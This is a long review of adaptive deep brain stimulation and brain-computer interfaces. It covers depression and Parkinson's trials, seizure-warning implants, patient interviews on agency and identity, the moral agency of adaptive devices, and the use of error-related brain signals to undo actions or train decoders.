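Earlier trials of constant stimulation show why a control group matters. *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*, a set of slides by Krystal, Chang and colleagues on their current trial, summarises the two largest. In one, 20 per cent of patients responded to real stimulation and 14 per cent to a sham. In the other, with 90 patients, the figures were 20 and 17 per cent, and the investigators stopped halfway because the trial was unlikely to succeed. Krystal and colleagues argue that constant stimulation of one site cannot suit everyone, and that doctors can't find the right dose when its effect takes weeks to appear. These problems could explain the failures, but only a controlled trial can show that personalised, adaptive treatment does better.

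Their trial at the University of California, San Francisco, which included the woman with the amygdala biomarker, has such a test. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes the trial's last stage, a blinded crossover that compares stimulation triggered by the biomarker with bursts on a fixed schedule, a comparison her case did not settle. The slides list six participants but give no group results, and the trial was still running in December 2025.

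In Shanghai, 26 patients had at least six months of unblinded stimulation, then two weeks each of real and sham stimulation in random order. *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers predict therapeutic outcomes in depression* looks for signals that predict who will benefit. Neuroscience News reports that half the patients improved significantly and a third reached remission. The researchers left the blinded comparison for a separate publication. They hope the biomarkers will eventually steer stimulation in real time.

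A team at Zhejiang University announced more striking results for an adaptive system in November 2026. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) reports that all six patients responded and five reached remission, with effects appearing within one to eight weeks. If each patient had an even chance of improving, as in Shanghai, all six would improve only one time in 64, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the trial had no control group, so the results could still be due to expectation, the selection of patients or the attention they received. The team has not published a paper, and its leader founded the company that plans to take the system into registration trials in 2027.

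### Who can change the target

In ADAPT-PD, the maker, the clinician and the patient each controlled different settings.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which frequencies and how weak a signal the device can use, and which algorithms are available | Medtronic |
| Which band to track, the thresholds, the limits on current and the speed of change | Clinician |
| Whether to pause adaptive stimulation and return to the earlier constant settings | Patient |

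At the end of the test periods, patients could also choose which mode to keep. But a patient who wanted a different trade-off between stiffness and clear speech had to persuade a clinician to adjust the thresholds and current. Brown (2019) argues in *Modulating Agency* that designers and institutions build their assumptions into recording, classification and triggering, so the patient's influence depends on more than being able to switch the device off.

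The pause button is a safeguard, but it works only if the patient realises that the stimulator is at fault. When stiffness returns over several minutes, they might reasonably blame their last tablet. A researcher whom Muñoz and colleagues interviewed suggested that the device could announce a planned change and let the patient override it.

The effort this takes depends on how often the dose changes. In the first report by Oehrn's team, periods of high current lasted about an hour and a half on average, and those of low current about 40 minutes. That makes roughly 15 changes in a 16-hour day, and a patient could get used to a discreet buzz for each. The woman with the depression implant would have had to approve a burst every two or three minutes, which would be intolerable. Choosing the daily cap or the hours of treatment would be more practical for her.

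### Stimulation on request

Brown and colleagues consider giving patients more direct control through a deliberate brain signal, such as an imagined movement. Engineers have explored parts of this idea for treating tremor. In one system, people with essential tremor, a condition that makes the hands shake, wore motion sensors on their arms, and software adjusted the current to the severity of the shaking without any input from them. Another group has shown in principle that a stimulator can respond either to signs of tremor or to a command, using extra sensors implanted alongside it. This does not show how reliably people could give the command throughout a day, or whether they would want to.

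The case for it rests on an invented patient, Janet Parsons, who has Parkinson's disease and is giving an important presentation at work. Halfway through, her stimulator responds to her tremor, and the current slurs her speech. She would rather shake and be understood. The device detected her tremor correctly, so a more accurate biomarker wouldn't help. She needs a way to tell the device that speech matters more than tremor for the next half hour.

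Brown and colleagues suggest that the device should run automatically until the user gives a command, which would spare her the work of managing every dose. She might give that command just as well with a handset or phone, which would need no additional electrodes. Muñoz's interviewees pointed out that extra implants raise the risk of bleeding, seizures and stroke. A brain signal would make more sense for someone who shakes too much to press a button, or who needs both hands for the task that brings on the tremor.

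Self-dosing also carries risks. Janet might turn her stimulator off and then spill boiling water on someone, and Brown and colleagues ask how much responsibility she would bear and what training she should have first. Stimulation that feels good carries a different risk. One researcher in the interview study warned of "potential for self-abuse" with any stimulation of the reward system, and thought it wise that patients could switch their devices on and off but not adjust them. The woman in Scangos and colleagues' study found stimulation at her most effective site pleasurable and energising. Stimulation can also reduce inhibition and alter judgement, so a patient's request for more may partly be an effect of the stimulation itself.

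That is a reason to limit self-adjustment, but a weak reason to rule it out. The Parkinson's patients in Oehrn's study had already helped to tune their constant stimulation at home, and Koeglsperger and colleagues cite several studies in which patients reliably guided the programming with simple rating scales. A clinician could set limits and let the patient adjust the stimulation freely within them. With a stimulator in the reward pathway, the patient could turn the current down at once but would have to discuss any increase with the clinician.

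## What people with brain implants say about control

A patient with full control over a stimulator's settings can still feel that the device controls their life, while one with no say in the settings can feel freer than before surgery. Interviews can reveal these differences, which trials of adaptive stimulation rarely measure. But most people interviewed so far had constant stimulation or operated an interface themselves, so their accounts are only indirect evidence about devices that adjust their own output.

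One early implant falls between these types. It monitored its users' brain activity around the clock, as an adaptive stimulator does, but delivered no current. It warned them when a seizure was likely, and they decided what to do.

### An implant that predicted seizures

About 30 per cent of people with epilepsy have seizures that medication does not control. *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy* (DiLorenzo, Leyde and Kaplan, 2019) reports that many of them spend less than 1 per cent of their time in a seizure, but that not knowing when the next one will come affects all their other waking hours. DiLorenzo founded NeuroVista, which developed an implant and funded its first human trial, in which 15 people in Melbourne received it.

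1. Surgeons placed 16 electrodes on the surface of the brain and connected them to a unit below the collarbone, which sent the recordings to a handheld device.
2. At first the handheld device only recorded. Staff marked each seizure, using the patients' logs and audio recordings to confirm it. They needed at least five seizures in one month, each after eight hours without one.
3. Software calculated 288 features of the brain activity and picked the 16 that best distinguished the run-up to that person's seizures from the rest of the recording.
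4. The handheld device then showed a red light when a seizure was likely, a blue one when it was unlikely and a white one in between.

The team required the red light to catch more than 65 per cent of a person's seizures and to do better than chance. Of the 14 people who completed the recording phase, 11 had software that passed, and the other three had their implants removed. Ten people used the lights for four months. The blue light worked well enough to be enabled for only five of them, but four of those five had no seizures while it was lit. On average the red light came on 114 minutes before a seizure, long enough to take a tablet or find a safe place.

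The pass mark was based on catching seizures, with no direct limit on how long the light could stay red. A light that was red at random for half the day would catch about half of all seizures. One that was red for half the day and caught 16 of 20 seizures would clearly beat chance and pass, but its user would spend half of each day under a warning. Even the examples that DiLorenzo and colleagues chose to illustrate perfect prediction contain many false alarms. Over 33 days of recordings, the light turned red 14 times and there were five seizures, so at least nine of the warnings were false.

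A false alarm can also be hard to tell from a warning that helped someone prevent a seizure. If someone sees the red light, takes a fast-acting drug and has no seizure, staff have no seizure to mark in the recording. Many participants needed their software retrained about every four months. At the next retraining, the activity that had correctly triggered the warning would be labelled harmless, and such wrong labels would become more common as people got better at acting on their warnings.

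### Opposite experiences of the same device

In *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the participants, five in person for about an hour each and one by email. Four said the device had given them more confidence or control. One man felt able to get on with what he wanted to do, such as playing cricket. A woman who had been depressed and often teased because of her epilepsy could now bake and bathe safely. The device had seemed to her like an alien at first and later like a teddy bear, and in the end, she said, "it became me".

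Another participant ignored the warnings and carried on as before. The sixth had had seizures since she was 16 and had largely pretended they didn't exist. Her device was "always beeping and always red". Before the implant she had felt strange only during a seizure, but now she felt ill all the time and became depressed again.

Standard questionnaires did not detect these changes. *Prediction of seizure likelihood with a long-term, implanted seizure advisory system* (Cook, O'Brien and colleagues, 2013) found no significant change in anxiety, depression or quality of life four months after the warnings began. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a fairly large effect, and an average hides gains and losses that cancel out.

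Gilbert and colleagues describe both women as showing signs of self-estrangement, "deteriorative" in the one who lost control and "restorative" in the one who felt that nothing could stop her. It seems odd to call the second woman estranged when she says she has found herself. But the worry behind the term is reasonable, because a user can be more confident than the device's accuracy justifies. Software that only just passed would miss about a third of seizures, and half the users had no blue light to show them when they were fairly safe. The interviews can't show whether the second woman's device was accurate enough to justify her confidence, and Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that first-person accounts do not settle such questions.

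The implant's recordings could also conflict with what people believed about their illness. The seizure counts in participants' diaries ranged from 6 per cent of the implant's count to more than 13 times that count. Gilbert and colleagues think this kind of conflict harmed the woman who had never seen herself as epileptic. They suggest that, until the effects are better understood, researchers may decline to implant such devices in people whose illness already troubles their self-image.

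That advice is based largely on one patient, and it might have excluded the woman who benefited most, since she too had a troubled relationship with her epilepsy. A less drastic remedy would be to let users silence the beeps, or choose how likely a seizure must be before the light turns red. Gilbert, O'Brien and Cook point out in *The Effects of Closed-Loop Brain Implants on Autonomy and Deliberation* (2018) that warnings keep patients in the "decisional loop", because they choose how to respond. But the engineers had already decided how readily the device would warn patients, and the warnings were the problem for the woman who became depressed.

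Another decision was whether to keep the implant. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, followed one participant over six years. She reported that the implant had increased her capacity to act and that its removal had caused lasting trauma. The researchers regard the removal as a possible infringement of her rights because it took away abilities she had gained from the device. This is a single case, but few researchers have looked for others. The review *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* covers about 100 studies, only seven of which made identity an integral part of the discussion.

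### Constant stimulation and the sense of self

*I Miss Being Me*, by Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues, reports interviews with 17 people with Parkinson's disease about life after deep brain stimulation. The more their illness had alienated them from themselves before surgery, the more estranged they felt afterwards. As with the seizure implant, some felt a loss of control and others had a distorted sense of what they could do. But the interviews took place after surgery, so people who felt estranged by then may have remembered the illness as more alienating than it was.

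Sometimes the family does not welcome the change. Brown cites a 2006 study in which one woman complained that her husband had wanted to live like a young man since his operation. She preferred him "always nice and quiet". Her husband may have felt that the stimulator served his intentions well. Brown also discusses the philosopher Françoise Baylis, who holds that people negotiate their identities with those around them. Her view implies that neither the husband nor the wife has the final word on who he really is, but it does not imply that the wife should have a say in the stimulator's settings.

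Brown reports that some people who receive stimulation for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder could not tell whether an action was their own or a side effect of the current. A person with a tremor can look at their hand to see what the stimulator is doing, but someone who suddenly wants to spend money has no such independent check. With a constant stimulator, they can at least ask whether the urge began after the last adjustment at the clinic. An adaptive device may have changed its output several times that day, so they would need a record of those changes to tell whether the urge followed one of them.

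More recent interviews are more reassuring. *A Mixed-methods Study of Deep Brain Stimulation's Temporal Impact on Parkinson's Disease* (Spagnolo and Spitale, 2025) reanalysed Swiss interviews from 2018 to 2020 with three groups of six people, who had lived with a stimulator for one to two, three to six, or seven to ten years. Satisfaction was similar across the groups, which Spagnolo and Spitale say eases concerns about harm to the individual. But the groups consisted of different people, and anyone who had given up the device after three years could not be in the long-term group. People can also be satisfied with a treatment that leaves them little control. Spagnolo and Spitale cite a review of earlier interviews in which patients who had lost their sense of control late in the disease did not regain it straight after surgery, because they still had to adjust to life with stimulation.

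### Users who blame themselves

*What is it like to use a BCI?* (Kögel, Jox and Friedrich, 2020) reports interviews with nine people who had operated a brain-computer interface, and excludes anyone whose device only monitored them. The interviewees were aged 24 to 77 and had physical impairments such as paralysis or muscular disease. Two had implants in the motor cortex and controlled a robotic arm. The others had used devices that read brain activity from outside the skull, and one of them had failed to get the device to work.

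The eight participants who succeeded all felt they were the ones acting. Kögel and colleagues attribute this to the output usually matching what participants had in mind, and to participants thinking of the interface as a tool, which does nothing until somebody uses it. One man put his success rate at about 95 per cent and said he had been the active one even when the wrong command came out.

This attitude can conceal a faulty decoder. The same man, whom the study calls Walter, was annoyed with himself after errors because he assumed he had not concentrated. Another, Wolfgang, felt responsible because the computer could not help it, though he also wondered whether the measurement had been poor. Users who blame themselves have no reason to report a problem and may put up with unreasonable demands. Rudi, who raced in a contest for brain-computer interface users, had learned to suppress every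 emotion during training because getting upset would disturb the signal. He treated the need to stay calm as his responsibility rather than as a fault in the decoder.

*Consent in flux* interprets the self-blame as a sign that the interface had become part of the user, since people also blame themselves when their bodies fail them. The interviews don't support this interpretation well. Walter and Wolfgang had each used an interface for only three sessions. Nicole, who had used her implant for more than 100 sessions and said that the robotic arm "became my arm", usually traced failures to the training, the hardware or the software. Neil, the other implant user, thought of the interface as a tool. He acknowledged that tiredness affected his results but also blamed the programming and overheating robots. With so few people, the pattern could be due to chance, but inexperience explains the self-blame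 at least as well as the idea that the interface had become part of the user.

Participants may also praise an interface for reasons that have little to do with the device itself. Nicole missed her colleagues and the routine of going to work more than she missed the arm. Several other participants already had eye trackers or voice recognition that worked better than the experimental device, and took part because they were curious or wanted to help the research.

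### Implants that stimulate by themselves

Some direct evidence comes from people with epilepsy whose implants detect signs of a seizure and respond with a pulse of current. A study in *AJOB Neuroscience*, reported by Medical Xpress (2021), found no changes in their personality or self-perception. The Medical Xpress article's conclusion that the device does not cause such changes is too strong, because the study relied on patients' own accounts and people may not notice gradual changes in themselves. Still, these patients had the kind of automatic device that worries philosophers most, so the finding should lower expectations of dramatic effects, at least in epilepsy.

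The table shows how little of the interview evidence concerns devices of this kind.

| People interviewed | What their device did | Who or what decided on each output |
|---|---|---|
| Six with the seizure-warning implant | Showed warnings | Software gave the warning, and the user chose the response |
| 17 with Parkinson's disease | Stimulated the brain, almost certainly at a constant level | Clinician, in advance |
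| 18 with Parkinson's disease, in Switzerland | The same | Clinician, in advance |
| Nine who had tried interfaces | Carried out commands | User, through a decoder |
| Epilepsy patients in the *AJOB Neuroscience* study | Stimulated the brain in response to its activity | Software |

Seven of the 23 researchers whom Muñoz and colleagues interviewed about adaptive stimulation also raised concerns about possible effects on personality or identity. But Gilbert and colleagues, who reported the most striking changes in the seizure trial, warned that no study should claim to predict personality change from the presence of an implant alone. They could not isolate the cause even in their own participants, who had also been through brain surgery, a demanding trial and a great deal of new information about their illness.

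Clinical trials have done little to fill the gap. *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology* (Haag, Starke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 66 clinical studies of devices that respond to their users' bodies or brains, most of them for epilepsy or movement disorders. Only one had a dedicated assessment of ethical questions, and none evaluated effects on core aspects of identity. Nine reported measuring quality of life before treatment, and 15 afterwards.

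These counts cover only clinical reports, and researchers sometimes publish their interviews elsewhere, as with the epilepsy study in *AJOB Neuroscience*. But separate interview studies rarely have a control group, and the review shows why one matters. In one long-term study of responsive stimulation for epilepsy, 9.8 per cent of participants had suicidal thoughts or related events. Most of them had a history of depression, however, and a controlled trial found no significant difference in such events between real and sham stimulation. Researchers could test claims of personality change in the same way if they asked trial participants about control and self-perception before surgery and during sham periods.

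Researchers would also need to ask better questions. *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology* (Starke, Basaran Akmazoglu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed interview studies of many kinds of device and found a critical gap in what researchers had asked about agency, self-perception and personal identity.

### Working with a device

Goering, Klein and colleagues, in *Staying in the Loop*, worry that a stimulator which adjusts itself could take its user "out of the loop" in matters such as mood, where people expect conscious control. They do not conclude that such devices must reduce agency, because on their relational account people seldom act alone. People depend on others who understand their intentions and help carry them out, and a neural device could become one of these helpers. One of Kögel's interviewees, an artist who painted with an interface at home, described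 hers similarly, as a colleague and a "friendly helper".

The idea suits her painting software because she told it what to paint. A helper has to know what someone intends, and an adaptive stimulator that follows beta power receives no information about the person's intentions. It changes the conditions in which a person acts. For such a device, the relationship with the clinician may matter most, because the clinician can ask what the patient wants to be able to do and set the limits accordingly.

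Brown builds on relational agency. Other philosophers have argued that stimulation can make people feel inauthentic or weaken their decision-making skills. Brown objects that these views treat the device as an outside force that either gives people agency or takes it away, when many users spend their days working out how to live with it. For example, someone may use the device to stop their hand shaking at dinner but act more impulsively as a result. They have gained control of a movement and lost some control over their conduct, so a single score for "agency" would not describe the result. Brown uses the term "agential competence" for the strategies people develop to manage life with such a device.

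The seizure interviews support this view. The participant who ignored the warnings and the woman who planned her baths around them had each found a strategy that worked for them. But competence depends on the options a device offers. The woman who became depressed had no obvious way to use a light that was nearly always red, so it would be unfair to blame her distress on a lack of skill.

### One agent or two?

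In *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) ask who has wronged a patient if an adaptive stimulator alters their mind in a way they never agreed to. Only another moral agent can infringe a person's rights over their own mind. Lightning that triggers a seizure does not infringe those rights, nor does a painful memory that returns involuntarily. The device itself can therefore infringe them only if it is a moral agent separate from its user.

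Tesink and colleagues assume that an adaptive decoder can be a minimal moral agent. They follow philosophers who require only that a system act autonomously, respond to its surroundings and adapt. On this view, it doesn't need to be conscious or capable of bearing blame. Other philosophers reject this definition as too minimal, and Tesink and colleagues accept that the dispute is far from settled.

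Their main example is an imaginary patient, X, who has depression. She agrees to a self-learning stimulator that is meant to act on the same serotonin system as her antidepressants. After some months, the software detects the start of a depressive episode and, for the first time, stimulates the brain's reward circuits. This prevents the episode but leaves X euphoric, impulsive and less able to control herself. Tesink and colleagues compare the device to a surgeon who has permission to remove a cyst and decides during the operation to do a second, non-urgent procedure. X's consent to a device that adapts does not cover everything it might do.

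Whether the device has infringed her rights then depends on how it is related to her.

- **Two agents.** The device acts on X as another person might, so it can infringe her rights.
- **One agent.** The device has become so involved in producing X's thoughts and actions that it is part of her. The euphoria is then no more an infringement than a memory that pops into her head.
- **A hybrid.** X and the device sometimes act together and sometimes separately, and it can infringe her rights only when they act separately. Tesink and colleagues admit that it may be hard to tell which is happening.

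We can't decide between these possibilities from interviews, because feeling united with a device is poor evidence of being united with it. The woman who said of her seizure implant that "it became me" had a device that never stimulated her brain. It influenced her through coloured lights and beeps, much as a weather forecast might. An adaptive stimulator could shape far more of someone's thoughts without their noticing. By the causal test that Tesink and colleagues describe, there would be a stronger case for calling the stimulator part of its user than for calling the woman's implant part of her, whatever either person felt.

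### The maker and the clinician

If X and her device are one agent, the device cannot wrong her, but another person still could. Tesink and colleagues allow for this by adding the condition that no other person is infringing the user's rights. They think the designer and the doctor are unlikely to be doing so, because the designer loses control as the software learns, and the doctor does not choose each burst of stimulation and may not know about it until afterwards.

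That argument underestimates how much people decide beforehand. X's device could stimulate her reward circuits only because people had put electrodes within reach of them and allowed the software to use those electrodes for this purpose. Real devices are far more restricted. In the ADAPT-PD trial, the current could vary only between two limits that a clinician had tested, and the woman with the depression implant received bursts of a fixed length at sites her doctors had chosen. A manufacturer that removes such limits can hardly cite the software's unpredictability as an excuse, since it chose to make it unpredictable.

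Tesink and colleagues doubt that safeguards would always be practical, because a device that must stop a seizure cannot wait for a doctor's approval. This is a good objection to requiring approval each time, but a limit set in advance, such as blocking the software's access to the reward circuits, would still let it respond within milliseconds.

The choice between one agent and two also affects how they would judge a doctor who notices X's euphoria and does nothing. If the device is a separate agent, the doctor may be complicit in the wrong it does. If it is part of X, there is no separate wrongdoer to be complicit with, but the doctor may still have been negligent. In both cases the doctor knew what was happening and could have stopped it, so a patient's protection should not depend on first settling how many agents there are.

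Integration may even strengthen a user's claims against other people. If a stimulator is part of its user, a manufacturer that remotely changes the software without her consent is altering her rather than servicing a product. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* asks whether manufacturers should keep property rights over a device that has become part of someone's body. The participant who suffered when she lost her seizure implant raises the same issue. Her complaint against the people who took it away is so serious because the device had become part of how she lived.

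Consent is harder to arrange for a device that keeps changing. One researcher told Muñoz and colleagues that it was almost as though the treatment became a different one at every moment. *From trade-offs to translation* argues that consent given once is not enough for adaptive systems, and that users and clinicians must be able to understand and audit what the systems do, and to intervene. People can agree to a range of adjustments, since nobody could approve each one. X could have agreed to any current between two tested levels, at named sites, to treat low mood. The software could then have made thousands of small changes without her further consent, but moving the stimulation to the reward circuits would have required a new conversation with her. She could also have asked the clinic to call her if her sleep or spending changed sharply, since a euphoric person may be the least likely to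 object to that state.

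## Correcting a decoder with error signals, confirmation and withdrawal tests

A user who notices a wrong action usually has to correct it through the same decoder that caused it. *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface* points out that the decoder can misread a "backspace" command like any other, and that a separate control often requires abilities the user has lost. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to correct errors without a command from the user.

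When people see something go wrong, their brains often produce an error-related potential. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) describes its usual course on the scalp as a negative peak about 80 milliseconds after a mistake, followed by a larger positive wave between 200 and 500 milliseconds. According to the review *Errare machinale est*, software can use this signal to stop or reverse the action that provoked it, or to retrain the decoder so that the mistake becomes less likely. Retraining only requires the detector to be right on average, whereas undoing an action requires it to be right about that particular action.

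### Detecting and undoing errors

Electrodes in the motor cortex can pick up an error signal too, so an implant that steers a cursor may need no extra hardware. Even-Chen, Stavisky and colleagues (2017), in *Augmenting intracortical brain-machine interface with neurally driven error detectors*, had two monkeys select keys on a grid with a neurally controlled cursor. From brain activity shortly after an attempt ended, they could tell with 96 per cent accuracy whether the monkey had selected the right key. Before the attempt ended, the accuracy was 84 per cent. They then built a live system that undid or prevented wrong selections, which improved performance on a difficult task, even with a ReFIT decoder. For the accuracy tests, they had adjusted the difficulty so that the monkeys succeeded about 80 per cent of the time. Always guessing "success" would therefore have been about 80 per cent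 accurate, so the 84 per cent may be less impressive than it sounds.

In *Feasibility of Automatic Error Detect-and-Undo System in Human Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2018), Even-Chen, Stavisky and colleagues found a similar signal in two people with implants. Working from recordings, they detected 70 to 85 per cent of errors and mistook at most 3 per cent of successes for errors. Scalp recordings can be much less reliable. Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of people working with robots, in which average accuracy ranged from 54 to 87.2 per cent. All the studies took place in laboratories, and in most of them the researchers made the robot go wrong in 20 to 35 per cent of trials.

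A good decoder makes far fewer errors than that, which changes how useful the detector is. Suppose a decoder is right 95 per cent of the time, and a detector catches 80 per cent of its errors but also flags 10 per cent of its correct actions. Out of 1,000 actions, the detector catches 40 of the 50 errors and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 correct actions. Automatic undo would therefore reverse 4 per cent of all actions rightly and 9.5 per cent wrongly. The table repeats the calculation with different values, and its last two rows use the worst and best ends of the ranges from the two people with implants.

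| Decoder's error rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Rightly undone per 1,000 actions | Wrongly undone per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 160 | 80 |
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 40 | 95 |
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 8 | 99 |
| 5% | 70% | 3% | 35 | 29 |
| 5% | 85% | 0% | 43 | 0 |

With the first detector, wrong reversals outnumber right ones once the decoder's error rate drops below 11 per cent, so improving the decoder makes automatic undo less useful. Whether undo is worthwhile also depends on how bad each mistake is for the user. At a 5 per cent error rate, it is worthwhile if leaving a wrong action in place is more than about 2.4 times as bad for the user as having to repeat a right one. That may be true of a payment but probably not of a letter. Some actions, such as speaking a sentence aloud, can't be undone.

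A milder response to detected errors reduces the harm done by false alarms. Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, slowed the cursor to 30 per cent of its decoded speed whenever their detector signalled an error. They tested this live with three men who had spinal cord injuries and implants in the motor cortex. One, whose control was poor, hit more targets, although his paths were no straighter. The second improved on every measure. The third, who already hit nearly every target, improved on only some. All three found the task easier. Wallace, Benyamini and colleagues (2023), in *Error detection and correction in intracortical brain–machine interfaces controlling two finger groups*, had earlier worked on error correction in monkeys. According to Gontier and colleagues, that system stopped the movement completely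 and helped one animal stop more accurately. A slowed cursor still moves, so the user can see where it is going and steer it.

The detector learned to recognize errors from moments when the cursor was moving away from an assigned target, so it too depends on labels of the user's intent. If it were trained on detours around an obstacle, those deliberate movements would be labeled as errors, and it would learn to slow them down.

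### Disapproval, surprise or a slip

An error signal does not always mean that the decoder was wrong, so the right response depends on what caused the signal. *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning* (Xavier Fidêncio, Grün and colleagues, 2025) lists seven types of error-related potential. People produce one type after their own mistakes, another when an interface misreads them, and another when they watch a machine they do not control. Other types follow unwanted outcomes or unexpected changes in a task.

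| What happened | Undo the action? | Retrain the decoder against it? |
|---|---|---|
| The decoder misread the user | Yes | Yes |
| The user slipped, and the decoder followed correctly | Usually | No |
| The user changed their mind after a correct action | Usually | No |
| A correct action had a startling result | No | No |

Suppose someone imagines moving the left hand when they meant the right, and regrets it at once. If the software treats this as a decoder error, it will train the decoder to read a clear "left" as "right".

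The motor-cortex signal that Gontier and colleagues used is even harder to interpret. They found it in four people, at least 80 milliseconds before the cursor began to move away from the target. In three of the four, activity during this period resembled activity during the error, and the researchers suggest that users were anticipating the mistake. But the activity also carried less information about the direction to the target, which would fit a lapse in the user's own signal.

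The decoder's design could produce both findings without any anticipation. It calculates the cursor's velocity from firing rates smoothed over several hundred milliseconds, so the activity that sends the cursor astray must precede the visible error. That activity will also be a poor guide to the target's location. Slowing the cursor makes sense whichever of these explanations is right, but retraining the decoder as if the user had disapproved does not.

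The absence of a signal is ambiguous too. Achanccaray and colleagues describe experiments where a heavy mental workload or boredom weakened the response, so a tired user may let an error pass without a detectable reaction. Practice may help. Liu, Iwane and colleagues used a component of the error response to train people to notice small errors (*Brain‐Computer Interface Training Fosters Perceptual Skills to Detect Errors*, 2026). But training can't help patients whose stimulators change the current imperceptibly, because they have no visible mistake to react to.

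### Error signals as a reward

Reinforcement learning can train a decoder without labels for the correct movements. DiGiovanna, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2009), in *Coadaptive Brain–Machine Interface via Reinforcement Learning*, had three thirsty rats move a robotic arm to one of two levers. Every tenth of a second, the decoder read the activity of 16 to 29 units, nearly all of them single neurons, and chose one of 27 movements, including staying still. It learned a value Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after making movement a when the brain activity is s. After each movement it compared this estimate with what happened:

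δ = r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next brain state and movement, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. If δ is positive, the movement turned out better than expected, and its value rises. In the simplest version, reaching the target gave a reward of 1 and every other step gave a reward of −0.01.

The rats succeeded on 68, 74 and 73 per cent of trials, while random movements succeeded on 14.5 per cent. The decoder received its reward on the same trials as the rat received water, so both were rewarded for reaching the same goal. But the designers had programmed the decoder's reward, which required them to know the target. DiGiovanna and colleagues wrote that this reward should eventually come from the user's brain activity.

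An error signal could supply the reward. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues propose giving an action a reward of 1 if no error-related potential follows and 0 if one does. With the detector from the undo example, a correct action earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. A decoder that learns from many such rewards will come to prefer the correct action, even though the same detector would do more harm than good if it triggered an automatic undo. Random detection mistakes average out as long as the detector responds more often to errors than to correct actions.

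In *Unsupervised adaptation of brain machine interface decoders*, Gürel and Mehring (2012) tested this idea with a simulated user. The error signal was meant to appear whenever the cursor strayed more than 20 degrees from the intended direction, but the software flipped it at random some of the time. If the signal is right with probability p, it flags a share p of errors and, wrongly, a share 1 − p of correct movements. The difference between these two rates is 2p − 1, which is zero when the signal is right 50 per cent of the time. Consistent with this, once learning had stopped, decoders trained with 80 per cent reliability performed as well as those trained with perfect signals. The median error was about 30 per cent higher at 60 per cent reliability and far higher at 50 per cent.

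Learning by trial and error burdens the user. Every four seconds, the software either used its best decoder so far or, with a probability of 40 per cent, tried a random one. This continued for more than 1,400 attempts with a simulated user.

Consistent detection mistakes do not average out. Suppose an action earns 1 when the detector finds no error signal and 0 when it finds one. A user asks for a loud alarm, and the noise triggers the detector half the time, so the correct action earns 0.5 on average. If the decoder opens a menu instead, the tired user reacts only 30 per cent of the time, so the wrong action earns 0.7. The decoder will learn to open the menu when the user wants the alarm.

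Gürel and Mehring also tested a method that uses no error signals. Their software searched for the decoder that kept the user's control signals small, on the theory that people push harder when a cursor goes wrong. This worked nearly as well as using error signals. When the simulated neurons drifted, decoders that kept adapting this way made errors about a seventh as large as those of decoders that stopped adapting. But a real person who has given up also sends weak signals, which the software could count as success.

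Recent work still relies heavily on recordings and staged errors. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues trained their decoders offline and assumed perfect error detection. Participants in their snake game believed they were steering with imagined hand movements, but the snake followed a set path and took a wrong turn 5 per cent of the time. Even at this low rate, the error response was visible on average. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) criticises earlier systems for reducing an uncertain signal to a yes or no.

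Kim (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, added decoded error signals to the ordinary reward for a robotic arm that had to reach past obstacles. The arm learned faster with them and, at some weightings, also succeeded more often than with the ordinary reward alone. Someone therefore has to decide how much weight to give the brain signal, just as someone has to decide how much a language model should influence a decoder's output.

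Error signals also carry little information about what the user wanted instead, unless there were only two options. With Harrell's vocabulary of 125,000 words, an error signal rules out only one word. A system can get round this by using the signal only to start a correction. In a drilling experiment that Achanccaray and colleagues describe, an error-related potential prompted the system to read the supervisor's hand gestures, which indicated the right target. The robot ended up at the correct target 97.3 per cent of the time, although the error detector was only about 54 per cent accurate with the two people who tested it.

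### Acting, asking or handing back control

Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, proposes a general rule for when software should help and when it should check first. A supervising program, or gate, chooses the mode of assistance m at each moment t:

mₜ = π(Eₜ, Uₜ, Sₜ, Fₜ, Gₜ)

E is the evidence from the decoder, U the uncertainty, S the stakes, F the user's state (such as fatigue), and G the goals set by the user or a clinician. If the evidence is strong and the stakes are low, the gate selects fast assistance, and the software completes the word or smooths the movement. If uncertainty is moderate, the gate selects guarded assistance, such as a list of alternatives or a quick confirmation. If uncertainty or stakes are high, it selects slow assistance, in which the software prompts the user explicitly, does nothing, requests input from a clinician or returns control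 to the user.

The proposal is a framework with no experiment and no formula for π. A simple version would have the decoder ask for confirmation whenever the probability of a mistake, multiplied by its harm, exceeds the burden of answering. If the decoder is 95 per cent sure, asking is worthwhile when the harm of a mistake is more than 20 times the burden of answering. If answering is three times as tiring in the evening, the threshold rises to 60 times the morning burden. But if fatigue also lowers the decoder's certainty to 85 per cent, the threshold falls back to 20 times the morning burden. Although Nagarajan treats fatigue as a reason for more caution, it can also be a reason to ask less.

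The next table compares four ways of checking 1,000 actions, using the decoder and detector from the undo example. It assumes the software reads the user's answers correctly 95 per cent of the time.

| Policy | Wrong actions left in place | Right actions lost | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Automatic undo | 10 | 95 | 0 |
| Ask only after an error signal | 12 | 5 | 135 |
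| Ask every time | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | 1,000 |

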